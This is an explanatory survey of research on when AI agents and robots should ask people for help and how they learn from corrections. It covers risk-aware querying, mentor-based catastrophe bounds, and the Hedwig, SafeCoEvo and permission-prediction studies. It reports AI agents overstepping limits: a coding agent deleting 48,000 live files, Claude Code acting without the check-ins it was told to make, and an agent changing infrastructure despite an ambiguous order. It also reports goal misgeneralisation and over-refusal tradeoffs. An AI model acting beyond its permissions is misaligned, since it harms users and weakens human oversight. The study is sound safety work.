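Suppose people always shift a phone charger sideways to within 0.5 mm of the same place, but their height corrections vary by 5 mm. A robot that is 2 mm off in each direction receives a penalty of 16 for the sideways error and 0.16 for the vertical one, so it can experiment with height while staying close to people's sideways position. On three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded in 91% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% for a method that stored corrections without distinguishing between directions.

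Consistency is a reasonable guide to precision but is less reliable for identifying danger. People may carry a cup at many different heights, but always above a candle flame. The large spread would then loosen the constraint in both directions, allowing the cup to move down into the flame. The constraint-inference methods described earlier are better suited to this kind of limit because they look for places where nobody goes.

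Lin and colleagues reduce the need for human corrections by automating most of them. Their system switches among the learning policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a program assembled from ready-made movements. It periodically turns off the controller and program to test how well the policy performs alone. Across five real-world tasks, people controlled the robot 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard system with a human supervisor, and average success rose from 84% to 90%.

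This saves a lot of labour, but Lin and colleagues train the system to choose its helpers by their effect on the task reward, with a small penalty for using them. A person can still step in to override the robot for safety. If the robot causes harm that the reward doesn't measure, nothing in this training leads the automatic helpers to flag it, and the person's rare interventions may be the only signal of the problem.

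## Deciding when to ask a person

A person can intervene only if she notices a problem in time. An agent that recognises a doubtful step before taking it can ask her first, while she still has time to think. But each question takes some of her attention, and an agent that asked about every step would save her no work. The agent therefore needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

### What a question is worth

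Take the folder again, at the usual values of +1 for deleting junk and −50 for deleting an only copy. Suppose its owner always answers truthfully and interrupting her costs 0.2. An agent that asks will delete the folder if she says it is disposable and leave it otherwise. If p is the probability that it is the only copy, asking is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − 0.2 = 0.8 − p

| Chance that it is the only copy | Delete | Leave | Ask |
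|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 5% | −1.55 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −24.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 90% | −44.9 | 0 | −0.10 |

Asking is better than deleting once p exceeds 0.4%, and better than leaving the folder alone until p reaches 80%. Above 80%, the folder is so likely to be valuable that the agent should leave it alone without asking. A cautious agent should start asking at a lower p. If it judges each option by the worst 10% of cases, the lower limit falls from 0.4% to 0.04%.

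Asking helps most when p is near 2%, where deleting the folder and leaving it are about equally good. Asking is then worth 0.78 more than the best alternative. At 50% it is worth only 0.30 more, although the agent is far less sure of the answer, because the agent would leave the folder anyway and asking can recover only a modest gain.

The expected value of sample information is the statistical term for the benefit of an answer before subtracting the penalty for interrupting the person. It is the value of the best action after each possible answer, averaged over the answers, minus the value of the best action without an answer. One answer can also settle several decisions. At p = 0.1%, a question about a single folder is worth 0.05, which is less than an interruption penalty of 0.2. If the answer settles ten folders from the same project, it is worth 0.5.

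### Triggers in use

An agent needs the probability and severity of harm to calculate the value of a question, but it often doesn't know them. Most systems instead ask when a quantity the agent can measure, called a trigger, crosses a threshold.

| Trigger | The agent asks when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about rewards | Objectives that fit the evidence recommend different actions | Trivial and serious disagreements count alike |
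| Novelty | The situation is unlike those in its records | New situations can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous |
| Predicted failure | A model forecasts failure or a state the agent cannot undo | The model has to learn from failures, which are rare |
| Worst-case loss | Its plan would do badly under some plausible objective | It covers only the objectives the agent considers |

Systems can combine these, as ThriftyDAgger did with novelty and risk in the driving comparison above.

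The worst-case trigger comes closest to the value of a question because it takes the stakes into account. In an example from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), a person shows a robot how to set a table by putting a vase in the centre. She may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or next to a particular cup. The robot draws many possible reward functions from its posterior and makes a plan for the most probable one. It then calculates how much that plan would lose under each of the others, for each starting situation. It asks about the situation with the highest value at risk, which at the 95% level is the loss that the plan stays within for 95% of the sampled reward functions. It stops asking once the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit.

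In one simulated grid, the robot did not know the values of several cell colours. Using an older method, it asked questions where it was most uncertain about the best action, and its second question was about a position next to a blue cell. The answer could not have helped much, because every route from that side of the grid crossed blue. With the risk-aware method, the robot asked about a position next to a yellow cell instead. Over many random grids, this method also reduced the robot's losses faster. With a third method, based on information gain, the robot learned more from each question when people critiqued whole routes, but choosing a question took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method.

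Value at risk can miss rare harm entirely. If an agent plans to delete a folder that has a 1% chance of being the only copy, deleting it causes no loss in 99% of cases. The 95% value at risk is therefore zero, and the agent does not ask, even though asking would have been worth 0.30 more than deleting. For the same folder, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is 10.

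### Choosing the form of the answer

A yes-or-no answer takes little effort to give, but it doesn't reveal how bad the harm would be or what the agent should do instead. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot chooses both where to ask and what kind of answer to request. In one simulated task, the robot crosses a room containing vases. Breaking a vase counts as mild damage on carpet and severe damage on a hard floor, but the robot initially assumes that all its actions are harmless.

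The robot first groups situations with similar features, such as those with a vase on carpet. It samples at least one situation from every group, and more from groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. Then it selects a feedback format for the whole batch, such as approvals, corrections, rankings or demonstrations. It favours formats that it has learned a lot from and that the person is likely to answer with little effort, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. Finally, a classifier extends the answers to situations the robot did not ask about.

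Corrections alone prevented damage with the fewest answers, but they require a person to watch the robot constantly. Approvals took many more answers and worked considerably better when combined with corrections. The best order for the types of feedback varied between tasks, so it makes sense to let the robot choose as it goes. Across four simulated tasks, this adaptive method matched or beat the alternatives. In a navigation task, the robot's average cost of reaching its goal rose from 36 to 49 as it learned to avoid damage. A robot that knew every penalty from the start had a close average of 51.

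The simulated people always answered accurately and at once, and the robot was told beforehand how much effort each format would take. Some formats also introduce errors. When the robot asks which of two actions is safer, it records the one the person didn't choose as unacceptable, even if both are safe and the person picked at random. Enough of these rankings would teach it hazards that don't exist, so a practical version should let people answer "both are fine".

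### Adjusting autonomy from approvals and overrides

A person's answer can also show whether the agent needs to ask next time. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) build this into planning in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, where the agent chooses an action and a level of autonomy together for every situation.

| Level of autonomy | What happens | Signal to the agent |
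|---|---|---|
| None | The person performs the action | None |
| Verified | The agent proposes the action and waits | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | The agent acts while a person watches | An override, or no reaction |
| Unsupervised | The agent acts alone | None |

From past signals, the agent estimates how likely the person is to approve or override each action. It then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, including the cost of the person's help. A separate profile lists the levels of autonomy the agent may use for each action in each situation. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) strictly requires every plan to stay within this profile. If the agent predicts that a higher level would lower the total cost, it must get a person's permission before trying it.

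Basich and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors. The robot could see the colour of each door, but the meaning of the colours changed between buildings. On its first trip, it asked a person to approve 46% of its actions. By trip 150, it no longer asked for approval, leaving 12.5% of actions to the person and performing the rest alone. It needed about 275 signals to learn one route and about 375 to learn the whole campus.

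An agent should need more approvals when a mistake would cause a greater loss. Suppose a coding agent knows nothing about how often folders of a certain kind are valuable and treats every rate as equally likely. After n truthful approvals and no refusals, the chance that the next folder is valuable is 1/(n + 2). To get below the 0.4% limit, the agent needs about 250 approvals in a row. If the loss were 5 instead of 50, the limit would be 4% and about 25 approvals would be enough.

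The scheme handles cases well where the robot can't detect a difference that affects whether it can do a task. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell push doors from pull doors. The person correctly approves some doors and refuses others, but these decisions look random to the robot. The robot will therefore settle on a low level of autonomy for all doors, which is inefficient but safe.

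However, the agent learns what the person will allow, so it will be given too much freedom if she overestimates its abilities. Once an action reaches the unsupervised level, the agent also receives no further signals about it, so it cannot learn from her that a door that used to be safe now opens onto a building site.

Sometimes an agent will reach a point where it can't safely wait for an answer, so it has to ask before then. In another of the team's simulations, a self-driving car has to enter the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. While behind the obstacle, it can stop and request approval. Once it has pulled out, waiting is dangerous, so the person must either drive or be ready to override it.

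### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

None of these methods limits the total chance of disaster while the agent is still learning. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, investigate when such a limit is possible. At each step t, their agent observes a situation xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

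μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

An agent's chance of getting through a task safely is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Most learning theory instead adds up payoffs and counts an agent as successful if its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. By that standard, 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps are only a 1% error rate, even if one of them is fatal.

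The measure of failure is regret, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's:

regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs

If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through and the agent has a 96% chance, the regret is 0.03. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. Regret can be smaller over a longer run because the agent knows T in advance and can be stricter from the start.

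The agent never sees the payoffs, since in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's actions. To apply them elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what she would do now, and the possible difference in safety shrinks as the situations get closer. The constant L limits how fast safety can change as the situations grow further apart.

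Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero has, in the worst case, regret that approaches 1, the highest possible value. They construct a case in which situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into short sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and learning which one reveals nothing about any other section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has no answer for at least 90% of the sections, so it must guess there and will be wrong about half the time. Local generalisation keeps the average risk of each mistake to 1 in 40,000 if L is 1. But after about 450,000 mistakes, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

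The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore add the assumption that her policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class includes a policy for every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules that delete all folders below some size and keep the rest has dimension 1, because no such rule keeps the smaller of two folders and deletes the larger. In the construction with independent sections, the dimension grows with the number of sections.

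A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations the agent meets are somewhat spread out. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the researchers require a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite. The size rule has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary could always pick the next folder from the range of sizes the agent is still unsure about.

Under these assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm succeeds. The agent gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. It asks her at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that predicted her answer wrongly. At every step, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up the action that policy would take. Before acting, it searches its records for the most similar situation in which she took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks her.

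The proof separately bounds the number of mistakes and the harm each one can do. The random questions limit the number of mistakes because wrong policies soon lose their weight. The similarity check limits the harm because the agent acts without asking only if the mentor did the same thing in a nearby situation. The added risk is at most roughly the number of mistakes multiplied by L and by the permitted distance. The agent sets a shorter distance for a longer run, which reduces the harm from each mistake faster than the number of mistakes grows. The agent also runs out of unfamiliar situations to ask about, since only a limited number can be far apart from one another.

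### Adding reward and irreversible consequences

An agent that never deletes anything avoids destroying someone's work but can't free any disk space. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later. Its simplest example has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying actions has no basis for choosing between them, but it can find out which is better by asking the mentor once.

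Some theories compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting point. Some earlier theories compare choices only from the agent's current state, so an agent that had ruined everything would count as doing perfectly, because no remaining choice could make any difference.

The proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts:

total shortfall = shortfall from reaching worse situations + shortfall from choosing worse actions in them

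The second part is small because the agent rarely departs from the mentor's choices. For the first, the agent never sees payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The researchers can therefore choose payoffs that make it a catastrophe to drift away from the situations the mentor would have reached. An agent that also avoids this catastrophe will meet nearly the same mix of situations as she would and collect nearly the same reward. If its regret in the safety problem, measured as a sum, is at most R, its total shortfall in reward is at most (T + 1) × R, so the shortfall per step approaches zero as R does.

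The guarantee takes a very long time to become useful unless the situations are simple. If it takes n features to describe a situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constants, an agent with one feature to consider needs 10,000 steps to get down to asking on 10% of steps, while an agent with ten features needs 10²². Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

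The theorems assume a mentor who follows one fixed policy and is available at every step, but real supervisors change their minds, are sometimes unavailable and sometimes answer carelessly. The agent also aims to match the mentor's performance, so it inherits her errors. For example, if she would have deleted a disguised link to live files, an agent that deletes it incurs no regret.

The similarity measure is another weak point. Plaut and colleagues require the agent to judge distances between situations perfectly, and they describe reliable detection of unfamiliar situations as an open problem. The workshop robot would measure zero distance between a sealed box of glass and any other sealed box, so no threshold would make it ask.

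### An agent that asked too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen, Plaut and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to detect its own need for help. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that agents trained this way learn to run to the right-hand end and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. The agent plays skilfully but pursues the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

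Trinh and colleagues moved the coin and let the agent ask for help at any step. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, stood in for the human expert and supplied the next action. The first set of triggers made the agent ask when it was unsure what to do, for instance when no action had a high probability. Each trigger improved results over 1,000 levels, even when the agent seldom asked. But the agent asked most of its questions at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

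The team then tried a novelty detector trained on scenes from the original game. This did better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. But random questions roughly matched the novelty detector and clearly outperformed the triggers based on the agent's uncertainty, probably because they came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

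Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the altered game itself to test whether better timing was possible. These programs only decided when to ask, and both did far better than asking at random. The program that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges, where coins often happened to be. They conclude that the agent's representation probably does not include the coin at all. During training, the agent could earn the reward just by running right, so it did not need to represent the coin.

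This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the behaviour of one program, not on direct examination of the agent's network. The experiment also involved only one game and no human experts, and missing a coin harms nobody. The result still shows a problem for any trigger that depends on what an agent has learned to represent. More varied training may help more than improving the trigger. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared.

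### Learning more from each answer

Language-model developers face a related problem on a much larger scale, because training a model on people's preferences can take hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Most of these teach the model little. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for finding the informative ones. For each prompt, a model writes 16 responses. A hundred small networks then predict which response in each pair a person would prefer, and the system asks a person to compare the pair on which the networks disagree most. In one example, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative pair gave two different answers, "positive" and "Neutral".

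The method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match conventional training on 200,000. Some of that improvement came from updating the model as answers arrived instead of collecting them all first. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons could achieve what would otherwise take a billion, but they got that figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond their data. The experiment used a larger language model trained on real human choices in place of people, so the gain has not yet been shown with human judges.

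The method could greatly reduce the human feedback needed to learn about risk, but two problems would need fixing. Disagreement between the networks measures uncertainty but not the stakes, so the system could ask about matters of style instead of a rare but serious danger. The hundred networks also share the same underlying representation of each response. If that representation leaves out a hazard, as the CoinRun agent's apparently left out the coin, all the networks will miss it, and their agreement will look like confidence.

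### Dangers the agent does not suspect

An agent that decides when to ask based on its own risk estimate cannot ask about a danger it does not suspect. In the folder calculation, the agent should delete without asking if it estimates the risk at below 0.4%. More precise arithmetic would not have helped the coding agent that followed disguised links into a developer's live files.

Some agents ask questions even when they don't suspect a problem. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks at random as well as in unfamiliar situations, and Anand and Saisubramanian's robot samples every group of situations, including those it considers harmless. Both approaches can uncover errors in the agent's beliefs, but they work best for common hazards. Suppose an agent asks on a random 1% of steps and meets a particular hazard once in 1,000 steps. On average, it will ask about that hazard once in 100,000 steps, and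 in that time it will meet the hazard about 100 times. That may be acceptable if the harm is scratched furniture, but not if someone loses their work each time.

For severe harm, it is safer for the agent to decide whether to ask based on the kind of action than on its own estimate of the danger. In work by Xie and others, cited by Trinh and colleagues, an agent asks for help with states or actions that it predicts may be irreversible. An agent can more easily recognise that a deletion is permanent than that a particular file matters. Its prediction can still be wrong, so designers can also require approval for fixed categories of action, such as any command that deletes more than 1,000 files.

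Such a rule would have stopped the agent before it deleted the developer's 48,000 files, but it would also interrupt people over many harmless deletions. The developer might still have approved the command if the question had mentioned only an old test copy. A question that listed the true location of the files would have given him a much better chance of spotting the danger the agent had missed.

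## Language-model agents that learn from approvals, refusals and written corrections

Suppose the question about the old test copy had shown where the copy's files were really stored, and the developer had answered, "No, and never follow junctions when you clean up." His answer would have protected the files that day, but whether it would still protect them a month later depends on what the agent's software did with it.

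A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the text it receives. To make an agent learn from a correction, developers have to change the weights, change the text, or add a separate component that decides which actions are allowed.

### Where an agent can keep a correction

| Where the correction goes | What changes | When it takes effect | How to undo a mistake |
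|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The text the model reads before its next step | At once, until the conversation ends | Tell the agent otherwise, or start again |
| A memory of past cases | A collection of notes, from which the software picks the relevant ones for each task | The next time the software picks the note | Delete or rewrite the note |
| A written policy | A rule that the model always reads or that a program enforces | As soon as the software loads it | Edit the rule |
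| A permission model | The numbers in a separate model that predicts the person's answer | After one decision or a few dozen | Revoke a permission, or retrain without the bad record |
| The model's weights | The language model itself | After a training run | Return to an earlier version, or train again |

If the remark about junctions is stored as a memory, it may not be retrieved when it is needed. Software usually picks notes that resemble the task, and a request to clear out an old test copy does not mention junctions. A policy that the model reads before every task avoids this problem, but the model can overlook one rule among many. A program that checks for junctions before every deletion is more reliable, although someone has to write it first.

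A change to the weights has the widest effect and is the hardest to reverse, because one developer's correction could affect everyone who uses the model and nobody can pick out which weights it changed. A correction is also harder to undo when the software has stored it in several places. If the developer deletes a note about a refusal, a permission model trained on the same refusal will still act on it.

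### From single decisions to a policy in Hedwig

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that combines a memory, written rules and a permission model. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get past review.

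Hedwig first records which actions the developer approves or refuses, how carefully she reviews changes, how she edits the agent's plans and code, what she tells it directly, and whether the project's tests pass. It then uses these records in two ways.

The first is to save her corrections and explanations as short notes. At the start of each task, the software adds the relevant notes to the model's instructions. They influence how the model approaches the work, including whether it chooses to stop and ask a question, but they don't change which actions the software allows.

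The second is to train a small classifier that controls when the software itself stops the agent. The classifier describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, such as the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and how confident the model claims to be. It combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

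score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃ + b)

Here each x is one of the numbers, each w is its learned weight, b is a constant and σ is the S-shaped function from the driving experiments. After each decision, the standard update for this kind of classifier is

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η × (y − score) × xᵢ

where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and η sets the size of the step. Surprising answers therefore change the most. If the score was 0.30 and she approves, the weights move 14 times as far as they would if the score had been 0.95. The classifier starts from values that the designers consider sensible, and it keeps separate weights for each project.

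The developer can also write rules in ordinary language. Hedwig classifies each rule as a hard constraint or softer guidance and shows her its interpretation before saving the rule. In the team's demonstration, "never write to files under config/prod/" became a constraint that the software enforces regardless of the model's output. A request to reuse existing code where possible became guidance.

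When the agent proposes an action, the software checks the hard constraints first and then the score. In the demonstration, it silently approved actions that scored above 0.90. It also approved those between 0.20 and 0.90, but listed them for the user to inspect afterwards. It stopped to ask only when the score was below 0.20. If the user loses trust in one area, such as changes to the interface that other programs rely on, she can revoke permission for that area without losing anything else Hedwig has learned.

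A classifier trained on approvals and refusals estimates the chance that she would approve. With those thresholds, an action she had a 75% chance of refusing would go ahead unless another rule stopped it. That is tolerable for an edit she can reverse in seconds, but the agent needs to be about 98% sure that the folder in the earlier example is disposable before deleting it. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig does not yet account for whether a change is reversible, so a developer would have to use hard constraints to protect against permanent losses.

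Hedwig's use of the model's confidence is also risky. In the demonstration, the weight on confidence rose more than any other, so confident proposals became more likely to pass, even when the model had missed a danger.

### What the Hedwig test supports

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented developers on two small programming tasks that together required 11 file changes. The cautious developer refused every change to interfaces, data structures or configuration, while the permissive one approved 19 of 20 actions. Hedwig trained on 20 decisions from each, repeated three times. For comparison, the team gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another language model judged which changes each developer would have wanted to review.

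| Developer | System | Check-ins | Necessary check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with written instructions | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written instructions | 0 | None needed | 0 |

With the cautious instructions, Claude Code made two changes without asking, although the instructions explicitly told it to ask. This is a good argument for enforcing important rules outside the model. The evidence that Hedwig adapts is weaker, because its behaviour under the two histories differed by only two check-ins in a single run.

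The learned weight on risky kinds of change also shifted the wrong way for both developers. It rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one, although Shukla and colleagues report that a positive shift favours automatic approval. They may have described the sign incorrectly, or the classifier may have attributed the refusals to other features, such as the count of earlier refusals. That could easily happen with so few decisions and 13 features.

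Hedwig's creators present it as a working prototype and say the next step is a controlled study with developers. The study would need to measure whether developers catch more mistakes, as well as whether they are interrupted less often.

### Predicting a person's answer from her earlier ones

Hedwig learns from one developer at a time. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine each person's decisions with those of similar people in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each request, such as a travel tool's request for a passport number, participants chose to always share, share once, refuse once or never share.

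A language model then predicted each person's answers from examples of her other decisions and from her age group, education, gender and attitudes to privacy and AI. A second program looked for participants with similar answers and predicted that she would agree with them. When this program was confident, the researchers added its predictions to the language model's examples.

The combined system was right 85.1% of the time, slightly better than the language model alone (84.4%) or the second program alone (83.3%). When the system had a person's demographic details and stated attitudes but none of her past decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time, less often than if it had always granted access (69.3%). With decisions from one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

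These figures cover only people's firm answers. Wu and colleagues left out every "share once" and "refuse once" answer, which made up more than half of the total and presumably included most of the hard cases. They also left out people who had given firm answers to fewer than five requests.

Accuracy weights all errors equally, but the important errors for risk are the permissions a person would not have given. The system granted 15% of the requests that people had said they would never allow, and about 7% of all the permissions it granted were unwanted. That 7% may be acceptable for film preferences, but it would be far too high for a decision with the folder's stakes, where the limit is about 2%.

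Having the system decide only when it was confident made it safer. Its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 26% of requests and left the rest to the person. Accuracy also depended on how consistent a person's choices were. The system was right 49% of the time for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, because it applied her habits in one area to another.

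Past decisions are also an imperfect standard. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A system that predicted those decisions perfectly would learn to share data that the task didn't require.

### Decisions based on a written statement

A user could instead describe her preferences in her own words before the agent starts. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this with smartphone app permissions, which raise a similar question, in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* They asked 307 people in the United States and Britain to write a short statement about privacy and then decide whether various apps should have access to data and features such as the camera, contacts or location. Language models made the same 14,682 decisions, with and without the person's statement.

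| Model | Same decision as the person | Allowed what the person refused | Refused what the person allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the statement | 66.5% | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o with the statement | 70.4% | 10.4% | 19.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3 without the statement | 67.4% | 10.1% | 22.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3 with the statement | 69.9% | 6.4% | 23.7% |

The best result, 70.42%, was only about four percentage points above the same model without any personal information. Refusing every request would have matched people's decisions 56% of the time. Agreement also varied widely between participants. With personal statements, GPT-4o agreed with one participant in 22% of cases and with another in all of them. It did best for people with strong views who acted on them, and some of the largest drops in agreement were for people whose decisions contradicted what they had written.

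The percentages in the table are shares of all decisions. Of the requests that people had refused, GPT-4o allowed nearly one in five even with the statement. The most worrying cases were requests that Groschupp and colleagues had classed in advance as unjustified, for example because the app didn't need the data for what the user was doing. On these requests, Mistral allowed something the person had refused in 4.4% of decisions without a statement and 8.8% with one. A sentence such as "I grant all permissions an app needs" can therefore lead a model to allow a request that it would otherwise have refused.

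But people were not always right when they disagreed with the model. They refused only 55% of the unjustified requests, whereas GPT-4o, given their statements, refused 87%. The researchers showed participants 611 decisions that differed from their own, along with the model's reasons. Participants accepted 60% of the decisions in which the model had refused something they had allowed, but only 27% of those in which it had allowed something they had refused. Some may have changed their minds because the explanation was persuasive, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate this from the model being right.

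The most useful experiment on learning from corrections gave GPT-4o people's feedback in addition to their statements. The feedback made the model more cautious but not much better at distinguishing wanted requests from unwanted ones. When it also saw up to eight of a person's decisions and her reactions to them, agreement fell by about one point. The share of unwanted requests it allowed fell by 5 to 7 points, but the share of wanted requests it refused rose by 7 to 8 points. Specific written comments, available for 71 people, improved agreement by about one point, but again mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

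Accepting more wrongful refusals to prevent unwanted permissions can be worthwhile when the unwanted permissions do more damage. Groschupp and colleagues found that if GPT-4o granted access only when it was completely confident, it could decide 64% of cases without allowing anything a person had refused. However, about 30% of those decisions wrongly refused something the person had allowed, and the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same data they tested it on. Users would soon look for a way to turn off an agent that refused so often.

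### Lessons stored after each task

A permission model's output cannot show why an action was wrong. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps explanations as text and also trains a separate safety model. After each task, a language model reads a record of the agent's actions and an assessment of the result. It can then edit the agent's safety instructions, notes on past cases, written procedures, policy for using the safety model, or file of lessons about what the agent may do.

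The permission file covers cases in which an agent sends, deletes, buys or publishes something beyond what the user authorised. Lessons must be general enough for other tasks and must leave out the original task's names and details. They should also include exceptions for harmless cases. A new written procedure requires the same failure in at least three separate tasks, so one odd case is less likely to change the agent's general behaviour.

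In one example, a user asked an agent to deal with power cuts in the "northern sector" of a city. The agent's tools listed only sectors 1, 2 and 3. It noted that it couldn't be sure which one the user meant, but ordered a maintenance team to sector 1 and tried to restore the power there. The system then stored a note that recognising an ambiguity does not resolve it, and that before changing critical infrastructure the agent should find out more, ask the user or offer a plan without carrying it out.

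The safety model, which labels individual actions as safe or unsafe, learns more slowly. Later training rewards correct labels and penalises wrong ones, with a larger penalty for passing a dangerous action than for blocking a harmless one. Cheng and colleagues kept several versions of the model and chose the one that performed best on a separate set of tasks, because further training eventually made the results worse.

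Over a sequence of 1,024 tasks, 28% of outcomes were unsafe when the system was not updated between tasks. This fell to 18% when the system updated its written lessons, and to 14% when it also retrained the safety model halfway through. The agent also completed far more tasks. A separate test on 300 new tasks, with all learning switched off, had more mixed results.

| Version | Unsafe outcomes in ordinary tasks | Unsafe outcomes in tasks with an attack |
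|---|---|---|
| No learning | 17% | 20% |
| Written lessons | 23% | 0% |
| Written lessons and safety model trained on the first half | 23% | 0% |
| Written lessons and safety model trained on all tasks | 17% | 0% |

The lessons worked very well against attacks, in which someone tries to make the agent use a malicious tool. They didn't help with ordinary tasks, where two of the three versions did worse than the system that had learned nothing. There were only 100 ordinary tasks, so a difference of six could be chance. Still, the results are no reason to expect lessons about one everyday danger to prevent a different one. Attacks probably have more in common with one another than ordinary mistakes do.

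The feedback in these experiments came from evaluators built into the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), not from people. Cheng and colleagues therefore show what an agent can do when it receives an assessment as soon as each task ends. A user who comments on one task in fifty, and sometimes blames the wrong step, would give the agent much less to learn from.

### Training on what users write next

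Users often give language models feedback without meaning to. If an agent suggests deleting a folder and the user replies, "You should have checked for a backup first," the reply identifies both the mistake and the remedy. Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, a method proposed in 2025, uses such replies to update the model's weights.

In one version of the method, a model rewrites its original answer using the user's reply. Training then makes the rewritten answer more probable than the original as a response to the first request. The next time a user asks for more disk space, the model should be more likely to check for a backup before anyone complains. The simulated car learned to prefer its supervisor's steering in a similar way, but here the model writes the better alternative itself, guided by the person's words.

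In the other version, a reward model scores possible answers using information about the user from her earlier conversations, so it doesn't need an explicit complaint about each one. Both versions tie what the model learns to a description of the user, so it can learn to give short answers to one person who wants them without giving them to everybody.

The researchers reported that models trained this way were better at following instructions and matching users' preferences. Judging when an action is dangerous is a different skill. A user's next message can also be hard to interpret. "Actually, keep the folder" may mean that the agent misjudged the folder, or that the user has changed her mind since asking the agent to delete it. If training treats every change of mind as a mistake, the model will learn to avoid actions that were right when it took them.

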